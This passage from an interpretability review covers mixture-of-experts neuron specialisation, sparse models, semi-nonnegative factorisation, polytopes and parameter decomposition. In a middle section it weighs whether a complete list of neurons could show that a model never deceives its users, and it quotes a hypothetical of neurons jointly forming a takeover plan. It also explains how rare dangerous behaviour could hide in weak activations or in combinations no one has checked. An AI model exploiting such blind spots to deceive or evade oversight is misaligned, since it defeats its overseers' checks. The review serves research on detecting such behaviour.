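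Mixture-of-experts models also limit the number of active neurons. Developers use these models for efficiency, but the models may also need less superposition. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier designs that also aim for interpretability. Monet builds sparse dictionary learning, the technique behind SAEs, into pretraining, and MoE-X encourages sparse, interpretable neurons within each expert.

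In a standard mixture-of-experts layer, all selected experts add their outputs to the same coordinates of the residual stream. Mankash and colleagues instead restricted each expert to writing to a single coordinate of its own, while still letting it read the whole stream. Each layer has 768 experts, one per coordinate, with eight neurons each, and the router selects 38 experts per token. This design makes the coordinates special axes for the layer's output, which an ordinary layer doesn't have.

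A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages that strongly activated it, and then rated how well the description fitted 20 others. A vague description such as "technical text" could score well on almost anything, so Mankash and colleagues corrected for this with

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q},$$

where $r$ is the average rating for the right description and $q$ the rating for a description borrowed from another coordinate. A coordinate with $r = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$ scores 0.5.

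| Model | Right description ($r$) | Borrowed description ($q$) | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 | 2.220 |
| Separate coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 2.417 |

A coordinate's own description fits about equally well in all three models. A description borrowed from another coordinate fits much worse in the model whose experts have separate coordinates than in the other two, so the coordinates in that model differ more in subject. In the other two models, the coordinates are no easier to describe than random directions, as theory predicts for the output of a feed-forward layer.

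These results describe the layer's output, not its neurons. A standard mixture of experts could score badly even if its neurons were perfectly separable, because many neurons contribute to each output coordinate. In the new design, each output coordinate combines eight neurons, and the test doesn't examine them separately. The comparison therefore shows that giving experts separate output coordinates makes the output easier to interpret, but not whether routing separates neurons.

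The network with separate coordinates also had a clearly higher loss than the standard mixture of experts, although the standard one used 3.3% more computation per token and had about a third more weights. If experts predict better when they can write to the same coordinates, sharing coordinates is useful to the model and not just an accident.

### Neurons that matter for one subject

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the neurons themselves in six existing models, including three from the Qwen3 family. They scored each neuron's importance for a subject such as medicine or code by

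$$I_i = \lVert v_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\, h_{i,t})^2},$$

where $h_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$ and $p_t$ is the weight the router gives to its expert. If the router doesn't select the expert, $p_t$ is zero. On a single token with an activation of 3, a routing weight of 0.2 and an output vector of length 2, the score is 1.2.

For each subject, the researchers selected the most important 6.25% of the neurons in every layer. Selections based on two sets of texts on the same subject overlapped by 58–74%. Selections for different subjects overlapped by 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random selections. Which neurons are important therefore depends strongly on the subject, but different subjects share more of them than chance would produce.

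Routing could produce some of this pattern by itself. If the router sends most medical text to the same few experts, neurons in those experts will score highly for medicine regardless of what they compute. Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap to expect if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, but chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so texts on the same subject also share important neurons within an expert.

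Many experts contained important neurons for several subjects. This helps explain how experts can look mixed, as Lasy and colleagues found, even if their neurons are more specialised. But a subject is far broader than a single meaning, so a neuron important for medical text could respond to both drug names and the layout of citations, or to one common word that medical writers use often. The format of the text also affected which neurons were selected. Multiple-choice questions and free writing on the same subject shared only 35% of their selected neurons on average.

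The study also does not include an ordinary dense model for comparison. The pruning experiments with code suggest that neurons in a dense model might depend just as strongly on the subject. Zhou and colleagues therefore show that neurons in mixture-of-experts models specialise, but not that routing causes the specialisation.

### How far the results carry over

A model built to have separate neurons may solve a task differently from an ordinary model with the same loss. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the differences are limited. Sparse and ordinary models did poorly on the same tokens about as consistently as two ordinary models with different starting weights, and both kinds of model made the predicted error on long lists.

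They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary four-layer model, with learned "bridges" that translate between their residual streams. They then changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

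This suggests that the ordinary model represents the type of quotation mark in a way that the sparse model can help locate. But the bridges connect residual streams rather than neurons, so the ordinary model could spread the same information over hundreds of neurons. A clean neuron in the sparse model therefore isn't evidence of a matching neuron in the ordinary one.

These experiments show that compression can mix neurons that were separate, and that limiting activity can separate them but requires a larger layer. Both results support the view that a shortage of neurons contributes to mixing. How much it contributes in a large model is unclear, because none of the experiments varied the number of neurons in a large gated model while holding everything else fixed. SoLU's smaller benefit at 64 layers is another reason to be cautious about applying results from small models to large ones.

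The low scores of the ordinary TinyStories models don't refute Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, though the two also seem to conflict. The models differ enormously in size, GPT-4o-mini is worse at describing neurons than the AI agents used in 2026, and the tests treat weak activations differently. If better descriptions raised the scores of the ordinary models much more than those of the sparse model, much of the apparent mixing would have been due to poor descriptions.

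The audit of Qwen3.6 and the good results for word pairs in Gemma 4 both come from mixture-of-experts models, so the cleaner neurons found there could be partly a result of routing and might not be typical of dense models. To test this, researchers could train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same text to the same loss, then describe random neurons from both by the same method.

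## What separable neurons would allow, and which other units compete with them

Some advantages of working with neurons don't depend on each neuron having a single clear meaning. Every neuron is arithmetically separable, so everyone who studies a model works with the same finite list of neurons, whereas two SAEs trained on the same activations can share fewer than half of their features. The neurons' terms also add up to the layer's exact output, so there is no reconstruction error to explain. Arora and colleagues could trace circuits through neurons without first training another network.

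Neurons also keep their identity during training, because their weights change in small steps. A researcher can therefore follow a neuron from one saved copy of the model to the next, as Cammarata did with the neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself". To follow an SAE feature this way, a researcher would have to train an SAE for each copy and then work out whether a difference came from the model or from the SAEs.

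All of this would hold even if every neuron were an uninterpretable mixture. If neurons are separable in meaning, each one on the list can also be given a short description, and if they are separable in effect, developers can make precise edits. A developer can permanently remove a neuron by setting its output vector to zero, and the edited model needs no additional parts to run. But this removes exactly one function only if the neuron has no other function and no other neuron compensates for its loss. Llama's addition neurons fail the first condition because they are also used for months and weekdays. Removing any one of the six neurons for the word after "an" changes almost nothing, so they fail the second.

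### Counting the parts

Llama-3.1-8B is a fairly small model by current standards, but its list of parts is already long:

| Part | Number |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 458,752 |
| Neuron poles | 917,504 |
| Attention heads | 1,024 |
| Pairs of neurons in different layers | about 102 billion |

Someone who spent one minute on each pole would need about 1,900 eight-hour days, but Choi and colleagues have already generated descriptions for every pole by machine. The connections between neurons are a bigger obstacle than the number of neurons. Each neuron adds to the residual stream and every neuron in a later layer reads from it, which gives the 102 billion possible direct connections in the last row. Most of them are probably negligible, but Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to account for most of the model's behaviour on a single rule of grammar.

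### From a complete list to an assurance

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines that developers who fully understood their models could switch off the parts responsible for cheating or deception, and watch a model's internals in real time while people use it. He adds that the field is very far from this. Cammarata thinks researchers can get there by understanding the whole network first. According to the extracts in thezvi, he expects this to be easier than looking for a vague concept such as "deception" among neurons that nobody has described.

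Suppose someone wants to use a complete list of neurons to show that a model will never deceive its users. The argument needs at least these premises:

1. The list includes everything in the model that affects its behaviour.
2. Each description is correct for all inputs, including those that nobody has tested.
3. The descriptions and the connections together determine what the whole model does.
4. A person or program that examined the list would recognise the parts that produce deception.

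If all of this is true and the search finds no such parts, the conclusion follows. Surveys of neurons provide some evidence about whether the descriptions are correct, mostly for strong activations, but much less evidence about the rest of the argument.

### Pointed objects and socks

Neel Nanda worries mainly about what neurons do together. According to Hindustan Times' summary, researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active at the same time as a neuron for socks. IBTimes UK quotes Nanda as saying that Cammarata's work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

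The example is fanciful, but neurons do jointly produce results that don't appear in their separate descriptions. For instance, the number 158 isn't in the description of any of the arithmetic neurons that jointly favour it. Testing every combination is also infeasible, since Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons and 16 quadrillion groups of three.

A defender of neurons can reply that a combination matters only if something in the model responds to it. Suppose the neurons for pointed objects and socks have activations $p$ and $s$, each equal to 1 when its subject is present and 0 otherwise. A later neuron with the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + s - 1)$ is active only when both subjects are present. That neuron is also on the list, with the description "pointed objects together with socks", so nobody has to test billions of pairs to find it. Cammarata's current view of neurons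 fits this reply. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional, he compares them to control flow, the instructions that determine which parts of a program run, and thinks it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

This is a good reply for combinations that a later neuron detects, but it doesn't cover neurons whose contributions add up in the logits, as the arithmetic neurons' do. It also depends on the later neuron's description including its response to the combination, and that response might be too weak or rare for anyone to have noticed.

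### Weak activations

When Tigges and colleagues ablated all but the strongest neuron activations in Qwen3.6's experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. This result is more encouraging for explaining most of what a model does than for making guarantees about its behavior.

If the normal loss is 2, a 2.9% rise averages 0.058 per token. The loss could have risen by 0.058 on every token, or by 5.8 on one token in a hundred and not at all on the others. In the second case, the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of its former probability in those places, so it would depend heavily there on activations that the descriptions leave out. Dangerous behaviour is presumably rare, so it could easily involve those tokens. It would help to measure how the rise in loss is distributed over tokens, and to describe weak activations on the texts where removing them raises the loss most.

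### What a list of neurons leaves out

Attention layers have no feed-forward neurons, so a list of neurons can't be complete. They also give neurons another way to act in combination. An attention head decides how much one token position should draw on another by computing a score. Leaving out normalisation and the adjustment for distance, the score is

$$x_a^{T} M\, x_b,$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the stream vectors at the two positions and $M$ is a fixed matrix. Each stream vector contains a term $h_i v_i$ for every earlier neuron, so the score contains a term

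$$h_i\, h_j\, \big(v_i^{T} M\, v_j\big)$$

for every neuron $i$ at the first position and every neuron $j$ at the second. If neuron $j$ is inactive, this term is zero, and if its activation doubles, so does the term. Neurons for pointed objects and socks could therefore direct attention to a particular word together, although neither would do so alone. No later neuron has to detect the combination first.

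Normalisation causes a similar problem because it makes a neuron's effect depend on everything else in the residual stream, as seen in entropy neurons. The argument might still work, but the list would need entries for attention and a rule for how all the entries combine.

### Replies from the optimists

Cammarata's best reply is that understanding some neurons makes others easier to understand. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each word filled in limits what the others can be. If a neuron's description is about Texas but its strongest inputs come from neurons about chemistry, at least one description is probably wrong. Bigger networks may make this easier, since he finds that they have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and more connections to check them against.

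These checks should work well for common functions. A function that appears once in ten million tokens provides far fewer checks, and several different descriptions might fit it equally well. The compounding is also a prediction about how research will go. Tigges and colleagues didn't measure it in the companion study, where they tested descriptions of single neurons.

He firmly concludes that a network's own mechanisms should at least be among the tools researchers use, but he labels the idea that they might be most of what the field needs "highly speculative". Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a more legible model is not proof that anyone can detect or prevent every dangerous behaviour. Chris Olah had raised the underlying problem two years earlier, writing in an update from Anthropic's interpretability team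 that even if researchers can break a very large model into understandable pieces, they still have to turn those pieces into an understanding of the model.

Many uses don't require a guarantee. A developer who wants to know why a model made a particular mistake can get useful answers from an incomplete list and test them by ablation.

### Groups of whole neurons

If single neurons back each other up, groups of neurons may be better units. Shilov and colleagues looked for such groups by finding neurons that matter on the same prompts. A technique called MoEfication divides all the neurons of a trained dense layer into groups, which then serve as the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer. It groups neurons that have similar input vectors or tend to be active on the same tokens. A small router then learns to predict which groups are needed for each token, and the model skips the others.

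MoEfication treats neurons as separable units. It sorts them into groups without changing them, so running all the groups gives exactly the original output, and errors come only from the groups that the router skips. Skipping groups should change the output little if few neurons matter on any one token, as the ablation of weak activations in Qwen3.6 suggests. But MoEfication is meant to save computation, so its groups need not each have a single meaning. Each neuron also belongs to just one group, which is awkward for neurons that take part in several behaviours.

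### Combinations of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, let groups overlap. They recorded a layer's neuron activations on $n$ tokens, arranged them in a matrix $A$ with one column per token, and approximated it by a product:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0 .$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a feature, with one weight per neuron. Each column of $Y$ gives the amount of each feature present on one token. The method, *semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation*, improves $Z$ and $Y$ in turn and keeps only the largest weights in each feature, so each feature involves few neurons.

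Suppose one neuron responds to all weekdays, a second only to Monday and a third only to Sunday. A "Monday" feature has the weights $(1, 1, 0)$ and a "Sunday" feature has $(1, 0, 1)$. A token with activations $(2, 2, 0)$ contains 2 units of "Monday" and none of "Sunday". Because $Y$ can't be negative, the method can't subtract one feature to correct an excess of another, which encourages features that work as separate parts. The weights in $Z$ can be negative because neuron activations can be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives this as the reason researchers mostly use the "semi" version for neural networks.

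Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, then write five sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, over 75% of features matched the first five sentences better than the other five. This test is easy to pass, since any difference in the right direction counts, but the features did about as well as those of public SAEs.

In the harder steering test, Shafran and colleagues added each feature to the model's activations while it continued the words "I think that", trying seven strengths and both signs. A language model rated the results for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and only each feature's best result counted. The new features beat the SAE features in every layer tested and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples. They also beat SAEs trained on the same text with the same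 number of features. This second comparison matters because the public SAEs contain many narrow features, so 100 broad ones might have an unfair advantage over a random sample from them.

The weekday features are the most informative about neurons. In GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues separated the neurons that all seven features share from those that belong to only one. They amplified each set and measured how the logits of the weekday names changed. These are some of the results:

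| Neurons amplified | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all seven days | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.4 | −2.8 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

The shared neurons promote every weekday, while each day's own neurons promote that day and suppress nearly all the others. Tuesday's own neurons mainly suppress the other days. The weekday features share far more neurons with each other than with randomly chosen features, so features with related meanings tend to share neurons, as Cammarata's recursive generalisation would predict. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this kind of compositional representation among the ways that neurons can look mixed without superposition.

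This method defines each feature as a combination of neurons, and the same neuron can appear in many features. However, Shafran and colleagues always used fewer than 500 features, while a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons. With so few features, the method can't show whether a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and its list of features is far from complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that systematic, large-scale comparisons with SAEs remain limited.

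### Regions of activation space

All of these methods describe activations as sums. Black and colleagues, who found that scaling up an activation could change an image's classification from cougar to cheetah, proposed using regions instead. In a network of ReLU layers, each neuron divides the input space into a part where it is active and a part where it isn't. Together, the neurons' boundaries cut the space into flat-sided regions called *polytopes*. Within one polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the whole network reduces to a single linear map plus a constant.

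For example, a network could have one input $x$, two neurons with activations $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, and an output equal to their sum. Below 0 both neurons are inactive and the output is 0. Between 0 and 2 only the first is active and the output is $x$. Above 2 both are active and the output is $2x - 2$. Black and colleagues label each region with a spline code, which has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, so the codes here are 00, 10 and 11. Moving from $x = 1$ to $x = 3$ keeps the direction of the input the same but changes the code from 10 to 11 and the formula for the output from $x$ to $2x - 2$.

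Black and colleagues report that polytopes can identify regions with a single meaning where directions have several, and that the boundaries between polytopes are related to boundaries between meanings. The difficulty is the number of regions, since thirty neurons allow up to about a billion codes, although many, such as 01 in the example, never occur. They accept that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions and would be worth using only if they allowed more predictions.

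The exact description also depends on ReLU. In a gated layer, an active neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, so the layer isn't linear even within a region. Smooth functions such as GELU and Swish have no sharp boundaries, so they need a "soft" version of the idea. Neurons matter here too, because they set the boundaries, but the description doesn't depend on what any individual neuron means.

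### Dividing the weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) studies the weights, which, unlike activations, stay the same for every text. It proposes reading each weight matrix as a product of two hidden ones, $W \approx CD$. $D$ unpacks the neurons' mixed activations into one number per feature, and $C$ computes new features from these and packs them into the next layer's neurons. On this view, the network uses neurons to hold features in compressed form between computations.

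*Parameter decomposition* instead splits the weights into a sum of pieces. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, compares it to unmerging a model, as if the model had been made by merging a huge mixture of experts and the goal were to recover those experts. Unlike MoEfication, parameter decomposition can divide a neuron's weights among several pieces.

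The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was impractical because of its computational cost and its sensitivity to settings, according to Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, who introduced a more scalable method. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as

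$$W \approx \sum_c p_c\, q_c^{T},$$

where each term, or subcomponent, measures how far the input points along $q_c$ and writes the result along $p_c$. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate features in superposition.

A list of neurons is one decomposition of this kind. In a plain layer's input matrix, each neuron contributes a term that reads along its input vector and writes to that neuron alone. Parameter decomposition could therefore find that neurons are parts without assuming it. Comparing the subcomponents with neurons weight by weight, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for transcoder features, would show how often the two match.

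### Testing combinations automatically

To choose among the many possible sums, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how important each subcomponent is for each token. Training favours marking few subcomponents as important, but removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's predictions unchanged.

Unimportant parts must be removable "in any combination" because a weaker test can miss parts that matter. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing either one shifts the logit by 3, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all unimportant parts together would miss them. Neurons 1 and 3 in the toy layer from the start of the report have the opposite relationship, since each can be removed without effect only while the other is present. Testing every combination detects both cases.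 The 2025 method checked random combinations. The 2026 method also searches for the combination that does the most damage, which is close to what answering Nanda's objection would require.

The decomposition ended up with 9,972 subcomponents in regular use, of which 205 were important on an average token. The loss depends on which ones stay in the model:

| What stays in the model | Loss |
|---|---|
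| The original weights | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| The important ones, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the important subcomponents reproduce it only roughly. A search for a damaging combination of unimportant parts produced a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. For comparison, Shilov and colleagues required 0.7 before they called a group of neurons necessary. Parts classified as unimportant can therefore matter a great deal in some combinations, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

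According to the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the search was important for finding the right parts of circuits, and this casts doubt on circuits found by other methods. That doubt also applies to neuron circuits, since Arora and colleagues tested theirs by ablating everything else at once.

### How the pieces compare with features and neurons

As with neurons, the researcher doesn't choose the number of subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method between half and four times its usual capacity, it still used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents (counted slightly differently). The number of transcoder features in use, however, grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. With the same number of active units, the subcomponents also gave better predictions than transcoders, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same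 objectives.

The model has 12,288 neurons in its feed-forward layers, more than the number of subcomponents in use in the whole network. This is surprising if the model uses superposition to represent many more features than it has neurons in its layers. But the subcomponent count excludes those that are almost never important, and most of the additional features should be among them.

Subcomponents may also mix unrelated computations, although they are designed not to. In some decompositions, one subcomponent seemed to take part in two such computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative, which is the problem of the two poles again. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequent use to encourage such subcomponents to split. As a proof of concept, they also edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

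*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines single weights as units. In a transformer with most of its connections removed, 12 to 31% of the weights each had a single short description of their function. When weights are the units, a neuron is little more than a point where they connect. Individual weights in an ordinary transformer may be harder to describe, because each neuron has many more of them.

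### Attention without heads

The advantage of parameter decomposition over neurons is clearest in attention layers. Every query and key subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues examined in one layer had weights in more than one head, although heads are the obvious units there. One pair of subcomponents, active on nearly every token, makes several heads attend to recent words. Removing the query half greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other query subcomponents had little effect. Studying only the head that attends most to the previous word would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

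In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will use different tools for the residual stream and for attention, rather than one unit throughout. He expects parameter decomposition to be used for attention, and regards feed-forward layers as already fairly sparse and tractable. Goodfire develops several of these tools, so it has an interest in their success. But using different tools for different parts of the model would fit the architecture, because the nonlinearity that gives neurons their special axes exists only inside the feed-forward layers.
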